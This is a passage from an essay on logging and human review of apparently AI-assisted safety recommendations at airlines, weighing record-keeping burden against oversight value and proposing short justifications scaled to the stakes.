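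A small airline will find it harder to separate people's roles. The manager who asks the question probably also checks the answer, and may be the only person who understands it. Two small operators could review each other's records if they first removed anything that identifies a crew.

### Paperwork that nobody reads

Many people who have worked with a safety management system will object that full logging produces thousands of pages that nobody reads. A manager who must give a reason for every decision will soon paste in "reviewed and found acceptable", which completes the record but gives an auditor nothing to check. She may also leave out her doubts if she fears that a lawyer may read them after an accident.

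The objection is weak for the fields that software fills in, because nobody needs to read the model's version number until something goes wrong, just as nobody reads most flight recordings. It is much stronger for the fields that people write. If staff spent 20 minutes on these fields for each of 600 recommendations a year, that would take 200 hours, and they would otherwise spend some of that time reading crew reports.

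The written part should be short, with its length depending on what is at stake. For a routine briefing, the analyst could list which reports she read and which claims failed, and the manager could add a sentence or two. The fuller account that SayFlight recommends would suit perhaps a dozen decisions a year. If 50 consecutive entries give the same reason, or no reviewer has changed or rejected a draft in six months, people have probably stopped checking, and adding another field to the form won't make them start again.
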